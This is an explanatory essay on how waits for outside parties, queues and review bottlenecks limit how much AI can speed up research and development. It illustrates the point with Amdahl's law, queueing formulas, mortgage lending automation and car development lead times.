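# How waiting on outside people limits AI-driven speedups in research and development

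## How waiting limits a faster process

In a research and development project, people inside the organisation design, calculate, write and test, then wait while a regulator reads the file, a supplier makes a part or a referee reads the manuscript. Artificial intelligence (AI) is taking over a growing share of the inside work and often does it much faster than people do. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take as long as the waiting, which limits how much AI can speed it up. This limit matters for product development generally, and in particular for forecasts of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress would accelerate sharply because AI does much of the research.

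Elapsed time is the calendar time from a project's start to its finish. Part of it is work time, when someone or something is working on the project. An outside wait is a period when work stops until a person or organization outside the automated work responds. The wait includes the time the responder spends reading. If an inspector gets to a file after six weeks and needs twenty minutes to read it, the wait is six weeks and twenty minutes.

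Other delays don't depend on anyone's response. Cells take days to grow, and a trial that measures survival at two years takes two years. A team may also queue for scarce equipment, such as a telescope or a computer cluster. The same formulas cover all these delays, but the remedies differ. An agency can hire more examiners, and a laboratory can sometimes buy a second machine, but neither can make a tumour respond sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a theoretical model of how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, draws part of this distinction. It models the human judgement needed to specify and check work, and leaves out laboratory experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval as a separate bottleneck. That second group still combines biological and administrative delays, which are worth measuring separately because reorganising a regulator's office can shorten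 only the administrative ones.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest project is a single file of steps, each starting when the last one ends. Its elapsed time is work plus waits. If the work becomes s times faster and the waits stay as they were, then

speedup = (work + waits) / (work/s + waits)

As s grows, work/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches (work + waits) / waits. This limit is the speedup ceiling, the overall speedup if the automated work took no time. It equals one divided by the waits' share of the original elapsed time. A project that spends half its time waiting can therefore go at most twice as fast, and one that spends a tenth of its time waiting can go at most ten times as fast.

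Take a 12-month project with 7 months of inside work and 5 months of outside waits, all in series.

| Speed of inside work | Work (months) | Waits (months) | Elapsed time (months) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 3.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 times faster | 0.7 | 5 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 times faster | 0.07 | 5 | 5.07 | 2.37 |
| Instant | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.4 |

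Making the work ten times faster saves 6.3 months. Speeding it up further, even infinitely, would save only three more weeks, because nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting. Halving the waits in the original project would have given a speedup of 1.26. Halving them after the tenfold improvement cuts elapsed time from 5.7 months to 3.2 and raises the overall speedup from 2.1 to 3.75.

The argument comes from computer design, where Amdahl (1967) was replying to people who expected large gains from machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs were "housekeeping" that had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might cut that share by a factor of two but probably not three, and concluded that housekeeping alone would limit any such machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. The paper does not contain the formula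 now named after Amdahl, or any other equation. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) applies that formula to chip design with AI. If writing the design takes 20% of the time needed to get a change accepted, a generator 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and even an infinitely fast one would reach only 1.25. The 20% is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement of chip projects.

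The analysis here relies on the simplifying assumptions that steps happen one after another and that waits stay the same length when the work speeds up. Both assumptions often fail, which can make the actual speedup larger or smaller than the analysis implies.

### The critical path

Most projects run some steps side by side. Planners draw such a project as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that need its result. The chain of dependent steps that takes the longest is the critical path, and its duration is the project's elapsed time. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recalled in *The origins of CPM* that the method grew out of a scheduling project begun in December 1956 at the chemical company DuPont with the computer maker Remington Rand Univac. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, already named vendors, fabricators and the customer among those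 whose efforts management must coordinate.

Suppose a firm is building a measuring instrument. It orders a custom sensor on the first day, and the supplier delivers it after five weeks. Meanwhile, the firm's engineers spend eight weeks writing the control software. Assembly and testing need both the sensor and the software, and take two weeks.

| Chain of steps | Original | Inside work 10 times faster |
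|---|---|---|
| Software, then assembly and testing | 8 + 2 = 10 weeks | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 week |
| Sensor delivery, then assembly and testing | 5 + 2 = 7 weeks | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 weeks |
| Elapsed time (the longer chain) | 10 weeks | 5.2 weeks |

In the original project the supplier adds no delay, because the sensor arrives three weeks before it is needed. But the instrument can never be ready in less than five weeks, so the ceiling on the speedup is 2. Amdahl's formula would give no ceiling, because no outside wait is on the critical path and the wait share is therefore zero. The supplier's chain becomes the longest one once the software takes less than five weeks, which needs a speedup of only 1.6.

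It is just as easy to overstate the floor by adding up waits that overlap. If the firm also applied for a safety certificate on the first day and waited four weeks for it, the waits would total nine weeks, but the floor would still be five because the two would run at the same time. Finding the ceiling on the speedup therefore takes more than a list or total of the waits. It requires setting every automated step to zero and measuring the longest chain again, using a record of which steps depended on which. Wang also asks for task timestamps with their dependencies, and warns against adding up the running times of separate tools.

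### Round trips

Some outside parties answer only once, but others answer many times, such as a reviewer who asks for changes and then checks the revised version. A round trip is one submission to an outside party and the party's answer. If a project needs n round trips that each take time L, and each submission depends on the previous answer, the project takes at least nL, however fast the team works.

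Six rounds of review take 18 weeks if each round involves a one-week wait for a reply and two weeks of revision. Instant revision would cut the total to six weeks, so faster revision can make the process at most three times faster. Short waits also add up. An automated system that stops a thousand times to ask its supervisor a question, and waits an hour for each answer, spends a thousand working hours waiting, or 125 eight-hour days.

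A fixed meeting schedule can eliminate the gain from faster work. If a committee meets once a month and gives its answers at the meeting, a team that needs three weeks for revisions will be ready for the next meeting, so each round takes a month. If the revisions became instant, each round would still take a month, because the team would have to wait for the next meeting.

Faster work does not change L by itself, but it may change n, in a direction that is hard to predict. A team with spare capacity can check its submission more thoroughly and so need fewer rounds. It can also add rounds by submitting a half-finished draft and letting the reviewer find the faults, since producing a new draft takes almost no effort.

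### Queues

The length of a round trip often depends little on how long the reviewer needs for the job, because most of it is spent waiting in a queue.

The most general result is Little's law, which holds that the average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time an item spends there. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a student who receives 50 messages a day that need a reply and has an average of 150 in the inbox, so the average message waits three days. A chip factory that starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in process takes 45 days on average to finish each wafer.

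The proof works by counting the same waiting time in two ways. If you count the items in the queue every day and add up the counts, the total is also the number of item-days the items have spent waiting because, as *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) puts it, "An item in queue is also waiting." Dividing the total by the number of days gives the average backlog, meaning items that have arrived but that nobody has dealt with yet. Dividing it by the number of items gives the average wait. This requires hardly any assumptions, since items can be handled in any order and, over a finite period, can arrive irregularly. An outsider can therefore estimate an agency's average wait by dividing its average backlog by its yearly intake, without tracking individual files.

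Little stressed that the law, used this way, measures and does not forecast. It ties the backlog to the wait but gives no hint of how either will respond when more work arrives. That takes a model of the queue, and the standard one has a single server, here a single reviewer. Utilisation, written ρ, is the share of the reviewer's capacity that is in use: arrivals divided by capacity. Wu (2026), in *Queuing models*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), derives the result in a few steps:

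1. In the long run the queue must go from n items to n + 1 as often as it goes back from n + 1 to n. It follows that having n + 1 items is ρ times as likely as having n.
2. The probabilities therefore form a geometric series, and the chance of finding exactly n items is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ.
3. The average number of items works out at ρ / (1 − ρ).
4. Little's law turns that number into a time. Divided by the arrival rate, it becomes W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

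W is the average time from submission to answer, including the review. For a reviewer who can handle 10 items a week, the formula gives the following values.

| Arrivals per week | Utilisation | Average items with the reviewer | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.2 weeks |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 0.5 weeks |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 week |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 weeks |
| 10 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

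The review itself takes a tenth of a week, or half a working day, in every row, and the rest of the time is spent waiting in the queue. As arrivals rise from 5 to 9.9 a week, the reviewer's load slightly less than doubles, but the average time per item rises fiftyfold. Above 10 arrivals a week, the average never settles because the backlog keeps growing. At 12 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by two items a week, and after a year more than a hundred are waiting.

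A queue forms even when a reviewer has enough time on average to handle all the work, because time left unused on Monday can't be spent on work that arrives on Thursday. The busier the reviewer is on average, the fewer quiet days there are to catch up.

The formula rests on strong assumptions. It assumes one reviewer with an unlimited queue, which no one gives up and leaves. Items arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The formula also assumes that the queue has reached its steady state, which is a significant restriction near full capacity. At 9.9 arrivals a week, a queue that starts out empty needs decades to build up to its average of 99 items. The ten-week figure is therefore a long-run value that a new office would not reach in its first year.

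If review times did not vary, the average wait before review begins would be half as long, according to a formula in Wu's lecture. At 9 arrivals a week, it would fall from 0.9 weeks to 0.45. If arrivals were also perfectly regular, no queue would form until the reviewer reached full capacity.

The mathematician John Kingman found a more general rule in the early 1960s. *Diffusion approximation for stationary analysis of queues and their networks* (2014) credits him as the first to obtain an approximation of this kind from just the averages and the spreads of arrival and service times. For the average wait before service it reads

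wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × average service time

Here c_a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and c_s is the same ratio for service times. When both equal 1, the formula gives the same waits as the single-server model. It is most accurate at high utilisation and assumes arrivals and service times are independent.

Variability thus multiplies the delay that utilisation causes. Suppose submissions bunch up before deadlines, so that c_a² rises from 1 to 4 while c_s² stays at 1. The middle term rises from 1 to 2.5. For a reviewer who still receives 9 submissions a week, the average item now waits 2.25 weeks before review starts, up from 0.9. Lecture notes from the Technion in Israel give the other half of Kingman's result: in a heavily loaded queue, the waits of those who have to wait follow an exponential distribution. About one in twenty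 of these waits lasts more than three times their average, and a project with many round trips will probably have several waits this long.

A bigger office reduces waiting, up to a point. According to a limit theorem in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017), queue length close to full utilisation depends on utilisation and variability and hardly at all on the number of servers. At 99% utilisation, ten reviewers face about as long a queue as one reviewer does, but they work through it ten times as fast.

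### When faster work lengthens the wait

In Amdahl's formula the waits are constants. In a queue they depend on how much people submit, and people who work faster submit more.

Suppose ten teams share the reviewer from the table. Each team works on an item for two weeks, submits it and immediately starts the next, so the reviewer receives five items per week. Each item takes 2.2 weeks from start to approval, including 0.2 weeks for review. The teams then get tools that make their work 1.8 times faster. Work now takes 1.1 weeks, but the reviewer receives nine items per week and review takes 1 week, for a total of 2.1 weeks. The whole process is only about 1.04 times faster, compared with the 1.7 times given by Amdahl's formula if review stays at 0.2 weeks. If the tools improve slightly more, making work 1.98 times faster, submissions reach 9.9 per week and the long-run average time from start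 to approval rises to 11 weeks, five times what it was without the tools.

However, teams may wait for their answer before starting anything new, which limits the queue. With ten teams, there can never be more than ten items under review. Even if the teams' own work becomes instant, the reviewer clears ten items a week, so by Little's law each item spends one week in review. The teams are then about 2.2 times as fast as before, far short of the elevenfold gain they would have seen if review time had stayed at 0.2 weeks. The effect of waiting therefore depends largely on whether submissions come only from a fixed group of teams that hold back or from anyone who wants to submit.

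Waits can grow even when the number of submissions does not. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that either does each task by hand or checks a draft written by AI. By hand, a task takes one hour with little variation. With AI, checking takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that slips through and needs a long repair later. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but times vary much more. At one new task every two hours, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the team with AI, so the average task takes less labour but waits longer. Above roughly 0.76 tasks an hour, the team with AI has the shorter wait, because the manual team is then close to its limit and even a small saving in average time shortens waits a lot. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. The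 effect occurs because waits depend on variability, as in Kingman's formula, so it should hold wherever AI replaces many medium-sized tasks with many small ones and a few very large ones.

The model also gives a test for whether AI can enable an overloaded team to keep up with its work. Checking time plus expected repair time must be less than the time the task takes by hand, and the team must use AI for enough of its tasks. How fast the AI produces its draft does not affect the result.

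In a real office, a backlog doesn't grow without limit as it can in a mathematical model, because submitters lose patience, the office turns items away, or reviewers check less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less can be rational. When every minute on one draft delays all the others, a reviewer who wants to keep total losses down will let more drafts through unread. In one of their calculations, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the error risk at which the reviewer starts checking from 11% to 33%, so scrutiny falls as errors become more common. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on human review of AI output, reaches a similar conclusion for cases where anyone can submit and more output is easy to produce. Once volume stays above capacity, review happens in name only. Both arguments are theoretical, but they suggest caution in reading statistics on waiting times, since an overloaded office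 with short waits may have stopped checking.

Teams can protect themselves by controlling what enters the queue. Wang notes that an AI agent can produce more chip designs than engineers and testing tools can examine, so that candidates increase while accepted changes fall. To avoid this, Wang's condition is that utilisation stays below 1, taking into account the share of candidates that the team sends on to the slow checks. Quick filters can lower that share, but they can't replace the final check where the rules require one.

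### Many projects at once, or one long chain

So far, speed has meant the time it takes to finish one item. An organisation may care more about throughput, the number of items it finishes in a given period, however long each one takes. Amdahl's ceiling does not apply to throughput.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported on three scientific programs that ran on 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of each program was serial, which by Amdahl's formula should have limited the speedup to somewhere between 110 and 200. Gustafson's team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. They got there by making the problems larger. Scientists with a bigger machine seldom run the old calculation in less time, Gustafson argued; they take a finer grid or more time steps and let the run last as long as before. The parallel part grows with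 the machine, while the serial part (loading the program, for example) stays about the same. Gustafson's law measures speedup on that basis:

scaled speedup = s′ + p′ × N

where s′ and p′ are the serial and parallel shares of the time on the large machine and N is the number of processors.

The scaled speedup for the 12-month project is much higher. If the total time stays at a year, with 5 months of waits and 7 months of work at ten times the old speed, those 7 months hold what used to be 70 months of work. The old organisation would have needed 75 months for this larger project, including the 5 months of waiting, so the scaled speedup is 6.25. Amdahl's formula gave 2.1 for the same tools. Both figures are correct, but the scaled speedup measures how much more a year can hold, while Amdahl's formula measures how much sooner the original project is done.

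Gustafson's result depends on the serial part not growing with the problem. That is reasonable for loading a program but often not for human checking. Liang's model assumes that the effort of specifying, checking and correcting grows in proportion to the size of the task. If a project ten times as large needs ten times as much outside review, the 5 months of waits become 50 and the advantage is gone. Similarly, ten separate projects run side by side can all wait during the same 5 months only if the reviewers can take ten times as many files as before. The single-server table shows what happens if they cannot.

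Working in parallel does not shorten the waiting when each project depends on the result of the one before. Five independent projects with five months of waiting each can do all their waiting at the same time. If each project must start from the previous one's result, the waits add up to 25 months, however many people or AI systems are available. Real research falls somewhere in between, because teams can sometimes run tests together instead of in sequence. A team that would have sent out a hundred candidates for testing one at a time may be able to send them all in a single batch and wait only once. This works for candidates the team can already name, but not for ideas that nobody would have had before seeing the first results.

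### Ways to shorten a wait

Organisations that run up against these limits have several ways to push them back:

- They can make fewer round trips, for instance by putting six unrelated questions into one letter, which turns a floor of six weeks into one.
- They can overlap waits with work or with each other, as the instrument maker did by ordering its sensor on the first day, although automation leaves ever less work to hide a wait behind.
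- They can work ahead on a guess about the answer and throw the work away if the guess was wrong, which becomes much more attractive when AI makes the work cheap enough to prepare for several answers at once.
- They can pay for more reviewers, and near full capacity the effect is dramatic: a second reviewer on the same queue cuts the ten-week average at 9.9 arrivals a week to less than a day.
- They can take the step in-house, which removes the outside queue but also the independence that may have been the reason for an outside check.
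- They can replace the human check with an automatic one, such as a test suite or a formal proof, in which case the effort of checking need no longer grow with the output, as Liang points out, though someone still has to decide what the test should demand.

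## Mortgage lending after automated credit decisions

In the mid-1990s, American mortgage lenders began using software that made credit decisions in minutes, where an underwriter could take days or weeks. The change resembles an experiment because one step became almost instant while most of the others stayed the same, and lenders had to report application and closing dates before and after it.

### IBM Credit

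A case from a few years earlier shows the same problem inside one company, IBM Credit, which lent money to customers buying from IBM. Michael Hammer and James Champy described it in their 1993 bestseller *Reengineering the Corporation*. In the version retold in Loch's *Operations Management and Reengineering* (1998), one specialist checked the customer's creditworthiness, another drew up the terms and another set the price, and the request queued at each desk. A request took between six days and several weeks, according to Lumen Learning's *Back to IBM Credit Corporation*, a business-course text. Two managers who followed one request through the process found that it needed only ninety minutes of work.

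Ninety minutes of work is 1% of six days, or 3% if only eight-hour working days count. If every specialist had finished instantly and the queues had stayed the same, requests would have gone through at most 1.03 times faster. IBM Credit instead gave each request to one generalist, who used a computer system to handle all the steps and passed the hardest cases to a few experts. The average time fell from seven days to four hours, which is 42 times faster in calendar time and 14 times faster in working hours.

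Assuming constant queues is too pessimistic here, though, because these were waits for colleagues, and a colleague who works faster also has a shorter queue. By Kingman's formula, halving the time per task at a desk that is busy 90% of the time cuts the average wait about 22-fold. A lender that speeds up its own desks also shortens their queues, but not the queue at an outside appraiser's office.

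Loch simulated a process of this kind, with 4.8 hours of work per request and workers busy 90% of the time. Requests took 110.6 hours on average when they passed from specialist to specialist, and 13.1 hours when generalists handled them from start to finish. Keeping the specialists but letting routine tasks go ahead of difficult ones cut the average to 49.2 hours and required no retraining or new software.

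The simulation makes a large gain at IBM Credit plausible, but the story is poorly documented, and the mortgage data are much better. Hammer and Champy also reported a hundredfold rise in labour productivity, which Loch could explain only by assuming heavy automation that they never mention. *IBM Credit Revisited* (2020) argues that other factors probably contributed to the improvement. Hammer and Champy were promoting a management method, and according to *Revisiting Reengineering* in strategy+business, both later apologised publicly for the movement they had started.

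### The steps of a home loan

A home buyer usually first gets a pre-approval, a non-binding indication of how much a lender would lend. The main process starts once the buyer and seller agree on a price.

| Step | Who or what the loan waits for | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Application and documents | The borrower, sometimes an employer or bank | The search for a home, in part |
| Credit decision | Software, for minutes; an underwriter if the software refers the case | Most other steps, though a low appraisal can reopen it |
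| Appraisal | A local appraiser, who estimates the home's value | Title, insurance and documents |
| Title search | A title company, which checks who owns the home and who has claims on it | Appraisal, insurance and documents |
| Home insurance | An insurer, and the borrower who has to choose one | Appraisal, title and documents |
| Legal waiting periods | The calendar | The first period overlaps with everything; the second starts once the terms are final |
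| Closing | Buyer, seller and the agent who handles the transfer | Nothing, because it comes last |

Federal rules set the two waiting periods. The lender must send an estimate of the loan's costs at least seven business days before closing, and the borrower must have the final figures at least three business days before closing. Saturdays count, so a loan normally can't close until about eight days after the lender sends the estimate. Most borrowers who refinance their own home with a new lender can also cancel within three business days after signing, and the lender pays out only after that. Borrowers can waive these periods in a personal emergency, but software can't shorten them, because they exist to give people time to read and reconsider.

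The credit decision changed more than any other step. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes how lenders first tried to write underwriters' rules into software. This failed because underwriters relied on judgement that they couldn't put into rules. Predicting defaults from the records of past loans did work. By 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each had a system built on such predictions. If Freddie Mac's software returned "accept", the company would buy the loan without further analysis.

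In a trial at Freddie Mac, a one-page scorecard was faster than human underwriters and better at identifying risky loans. Staff used it to rate 700 loans in a few hours, while the underwriters took six months to review the full set of about 1,000. Over the next three years, the loans that scored as too risky went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that passed, while the loans that the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they approved.

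### Refinances sped up and purchases did not

Foote and colleagues then measured the business days from application to closing, adjusting for lender size and type, some borrower characteristics, and application volume. For refinances, in which a homeowner replaces one mortgage with another, the time fell sharply between 1995 and 1998 and continued to fall slowly until 2005. It rose again after 2007 but has stayed about 10 business days below its pre-1995 level. The time for home-purchase loans shows no similar drop.

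Both purchase loans and refinances had access to the new technology, but only refinances got faster. Foote and colleagues don't find this surprising. Buyer and seller often choose a closing date that suits their moves, so a loan that is ready early still closes on that date. Nobody is moving house in a refinance, so saving time on the paperwork can bring the closing forward. The comparison is imperfect evidence for this explanation, because refinances are simpler in other ways too and computers also sped up steps other than the credit decision in those years.

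Lenders later lost part of the time they had saved on refinances because of outside demands. After house prices fell, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made lenders buy back more loans that broke the two companies' guidelines, so lenders checked files more carefully. New disclosure rules probably added time as well.

### Time to close and the number of applications

Industry figures on the average time to close a mortgage come from Ellie Mae, a mortgage software company, and its successor, ICE Mortgage Technology. The trade press reports them in RISMedia's *Mortgage Closing Time Slips* (2017), National Mortgage Professional's *Home Loan Closing Times Tighten* (2018), HousingWire's *Lenders pick up the pace in closing mortgages*, and MBA Newslink's *ICE Mortgage Monitor* (2026).

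| Month | All loans (days) | Purchases (days) | Refinances (days) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 43 | 43 | 43 | RISMedia |
| February 2018 | 42 | 45 | 37 | National Mortgage Professional |
| April 2021 | 51 | – | – | HousingWire |
| March 2026 | 38.2 | 36.8 | – | MBA Newslink |

The methods behind these figures may have changed over the years, so differences of a day or two mean little. A change in method is less likely to explain the nine extra days in 2021. Lenders had better software than in 2018, but low interest rates had led many borrowers to refinance, and refinances still made up 56% of loans that April.

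In March 2026, home purchase loans closed faster than at any time since ICE began tracking the measure in 2019. A typical buyer took 11 days from application to rate lock, when the lender commits to an interest rate, and another 26 days to closing. Since the average for all loans was higher than for purchases, refinances must have taken longer, probably about 40 days. Refinance lending had more than doubled in a year, and busy lenders may well have put purchases first because their sales contracts set a deadline.

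*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence that application volume drives the wait. Between 2010 and 2016, lenders received almost three times as many applications in the busiest month as in the quietest, mostly because interest rates changed. The median time to process a loan ranged from 37 to 51 days, rising and falling with the number of applications. In late 2015, however, processing times rose while applications fell. New disclosure rules had taken effect that October, and many lenders were still adapting to them.

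When applications rose 10%, loans at traditional lenders took 1.3 days longer, or about 2.5% of the average. The direction fits the queueing account, but the increase is much smaller than in the single-reviewer model. Much of a loan's elapsed time isn't spent in the lender's queue, and lenders can hire or pay overtime when a boom lasts. Appraisers and title companies also get more work when applications rise, so some of the added days may come from their queues.

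### Lenders that automated more

Fuster and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether technology-based lenders were faster. They started applications with 135 lenders and classified a lender as technology-based if it gave a pre-approval entirely online. These lenders also checked documents with software and handled files in central offices, though they still employed human underwriters. Their market share grew from 2% in 2010 to 8% in 2016.

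The data cover nearly all US mortgage applications from January 2010 to June 2016, including a confidential field with exact dates. The main comparison is between loans in the same neighbourhood and month, adjusted for borrower income, loan size and other characteristics. Technology-based lenders closed purchase loans 9.2 days sooner and refinances 14.6 days sooner, against market averages of 52 and 51 days, which are speedups of about 1.2 and 1.4 times. Purchase times fell mostly because fewer loans were very slow, while refinances got faster across the whole range of processing times. Fuster and colleagues suggest that refinances leave more room for automation, because a purchase needed an appraisal, which a local appraiser still did by hand.

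Fuster and colleagues found little evidence that these lenders were faster because they attracted organised borrowers who send in their papers on time. If they had drawn those borrowers away, the customers left at other lenders should have become slower to process. The researchers found a small effect of this kind, about a tenth of the difference they were trying to explain, and it changed sign in a stricter test. The technology-based lenders had also grown most in places where loans used to be slow.

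Technology-based lenders also coped better with surges in applications. The paper reports that a doubling in applications added 13.5 days at traditional lenders and 7.5 at technology-based ones. Its figures for a 10% rise, 1.3 and 0.7 days, imply about 9 and 5 days for a doubling, but either way the technology-based lenders slowed down about half as much. The difference was clearest in the busiest months, as one would expect if traditional lenders were then close to full capacity. When applications rose, technology-based lenders' refusal rates fell relative to other lenders', so they weren't keeping up their speed by turning people away.

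These lenders didn't seem to be careless, either. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the riskiest large part of the market at the time, theirs defaulted about 25% less often than similar loans from other lenders. Some of that gap could reflect differences between borrowers that the data don't capture, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that these lenders saved time by skipping checks.

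### Doing without the appraiser

Lenders can also shorten the process by removing an outside party. With an appraisal waiver, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac accepts a value for the home without an appraisal. Waivers work best for homes that the two companies' databases already cover well.

In March 2026, 28% of the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought had an appraisal waiver, down from a peak of almost 50% in the refinancing boom of 2021, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae's $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026). The institute represents appraisers and so has an interest in the matter, but Milliman (2026), an actuarial firm, also puts the share at about a quarter in early 2026. Waivers covered around half of refinances in which the borrower took out no extra cash. They were much less common for purchases, at 19.9% for Freddie Mac and 11.4% for Fannie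 Mae in February (Appraisal Institute, 2026).

In return, the two companies accept the risk that the value is wrong. They have limited that risk by being selective. Bosshardt and Doerner, at the US housing regulator, found that waivers were more common for refinances and less risky borrowers. But the limits are loosening. Independent Banker reported that in 2025 the largest purchase loan that could get a waiver rose from 80% of the home's value to 90%. The accepted value has to be 25% too high before an 80% loan equals the home's real worth, but an error of about 11% is enough for a 90% loan. By March 2026 about 9% of Fannie Mae's purchase loans between 80% and 90% of the home's value had a waiver, up from 2% a year earlier. These loans are too new to have been tested by a fall in house prices.

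Fannie Mae estimates that appraisal waivers and similar alternatives have saved borrowers $3 billion in appraisal fees since 2018, or about $550 on each of 5.34 million loans. The estimate doesn't measure how many days they saved. A waiver brings the closing forward only if the closing was waiting on the appraisal. Waivers were most common in 2021, yet the average loan still took 51 days to close that April, probably because lenders themselves were overloaded.

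### The speedup so far and the remaining ceiling

Cutting a credit decision from a week to eight minutes, the fastest time Fuster and colleagues mention for an online lender, makes it more than a thousand times faster. The loan as a whole has sped up far less. If a refinance took about 51 days in the 2010s and ten business days (two weeks) longer before 1995, the time fell from about 65 days to 51, a speedup of 1.3. Purchases went from an average of 52 days in 2010–2016 to 36.8 in March 2026, a speedup of 1.4, although these figures come from different datasets and compare a six-year average with a record month.

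Today's purchase loans could close 4.6 times faster if the legal minimum of about eight days were the only remaining delay. Tomo Mortgage's *Online Mortgage Close Time*, a lender's marketing page, advertises closings in as little as 12 to 21 days, or 1.8 to 3.1 times faster than average, so some loans can evidently get through all the outside steps in two or three weeks. How much faster an ordinary loan could close depends on how long its appraiser, title company and borrower take and how much those waits overlap, but the published averages don't separate them.

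Many of these waits are easier to deal with than those in research. A lender knows on the first day which outside answers it will need, and can ask for nearly all of them at once. Each request closely resembles millions of earlier ones, so a statistical model could take over from the underwriter and sometimes the appraiser. If the model is wrong, the lender usually still has a claim on a house. Researchers often can't write their next request until they have seen the answer to the last one, and more original work gives a model fewer past cases to learn from.

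In one respect, however, mortgage lending understates how much time automation can save. Part of the remaining time persists because nobody needs the process to be faster. A family that has agreed to move at the end of June, for example, gains little from having a mortgage ready in May. A research team usually wants its results as soon as possible.

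## Car development after computer-aided design

Carmakers have a strong reason to finish early. *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) estimates that each day of delay in launching a very successful car loses nearly $1 million in profit. Engineers at all 20 companies in the study already made heavy use of computer simulation and computer-aided design (CAD), which means drawing parts in software. The industry therefore has a record of about four decades in which software did more and more of the drawing and calculating while projects still depended on toolmakers, parts suppliers and safety authorities.

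### From concept to showroom

A new model starts as a concept, which sets out who should buy the car, at what price and why. Designers then decide the styling, traditionally with clay models. Nissan is replacing these with digital tools and AI, according to Fortune (2026). Engineers turn the styling and performance targets into drawings, build and test prototypes, and revise the drawings. Production engineers prepare the factory and its dies, the heavy steel tools that press sheet metal into doors and roofs. Trial production and safety approval come last. In China and the European Union, an authority must approve a new model before it goes on sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars.

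CAD speeds up drawing and shows where parts would collide, and simulation can replace some prototype tests. But a car has more than 30,000 parts, and between 100 and 700 outside firms help to develop them, according to *Organizational Capabilities of Product Development* (Nobeoka and Fujimoto, 2004). Each firm has to make its own tools and first samples. The dies for large body panels take longest and usually lie on the critical path. Software can help design a die, but someone still has to cast it, machine it and try it out in a press.

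### Lead times in the 1980s

Clark and colleagues measured lead time, from the start of concept work to the first sales, for 29 projects that reached the market between 1980 and 1987. Each project was a new model or a major redesign with more than half its parts new. The companies chose which projects to submit and tended to pick successful ones, so the figures describe good practice more than average practice.

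| | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 6 | 11 |
| Average lead time (months) | 42.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Shortest and longest (months) | 35 and 51 | 50 and 77 | 46 and 97 |
| Carmaker's engineering hours (millions) | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Hours adjusted for suppliers' work and reused parts (millions) | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Share of bought parts that the carmaker engineered in full detail | 30% | 81% | 54% |

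Part of the Japanese lead came from simpler cars and from suppliers who did more of the engineering. After adjusting for price, new parts and suppliers' work, Clark and colleagues still found a lead of about 13 months. They saw no sign that Japanese engineers used CAD more intensively than others, so software couldn't explain the remaining lead.

Overlapping stages explained some of the difference in lead times. Japanese firms began designing dies before the first prototype was complete, and began cutting them before the last prototype was complete. Starting early is risky because a change to a door can ruin a half-finished die. Japanese engineers limited that risk by sending the die makers preliminary drawings and talking to them constantly. American firms also overlapped stages to some extent, but they passed on their drawings in large batches. Design changes made up 30–50% of the cost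 of their body dies, compared with 10–20% in Japan. More overlap was correlated with shorter lead times among the Japanese projects (−0.64) but not among the Western ones. With so few projects, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the engineers' accounts.

### Better software, similar lead times

Western firms narrowed the gap in the early 1990s. Ellison, Clark and colleagues (1995), in *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, credit changes in how these firms used suppliers, overlapped stages and managed projects. The gap then widened again, when Western firms had the better software.

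Nobeoka and Fujimoto extended the data to 74 projects with launches up to 1998. Adjusted to a standard car, Japanese lead times stayed between 45 and 50 months for nearly two decades, while Western lead times were mostly above 55. Yet in the late 1990s American firms drew practically all their parts in three dimensions, while Japanese firms did so for only about half. One Japanese manager described covering a room's walls with two-dimensional drawings and having everyone check them together, and this apparently worked well enough.

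Meanwhile, the average number of prototype cars built per project rose from 83 in the early 1990s to 188 in the late 1990s, partly because safety and environmental rules became stricter. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, which draws on the same research programme, gives another reason. Managers paid for more simulations and expected to save on prototypes, but engineers who had spent decades learning from real cars built extra prototypes to check the simulations.

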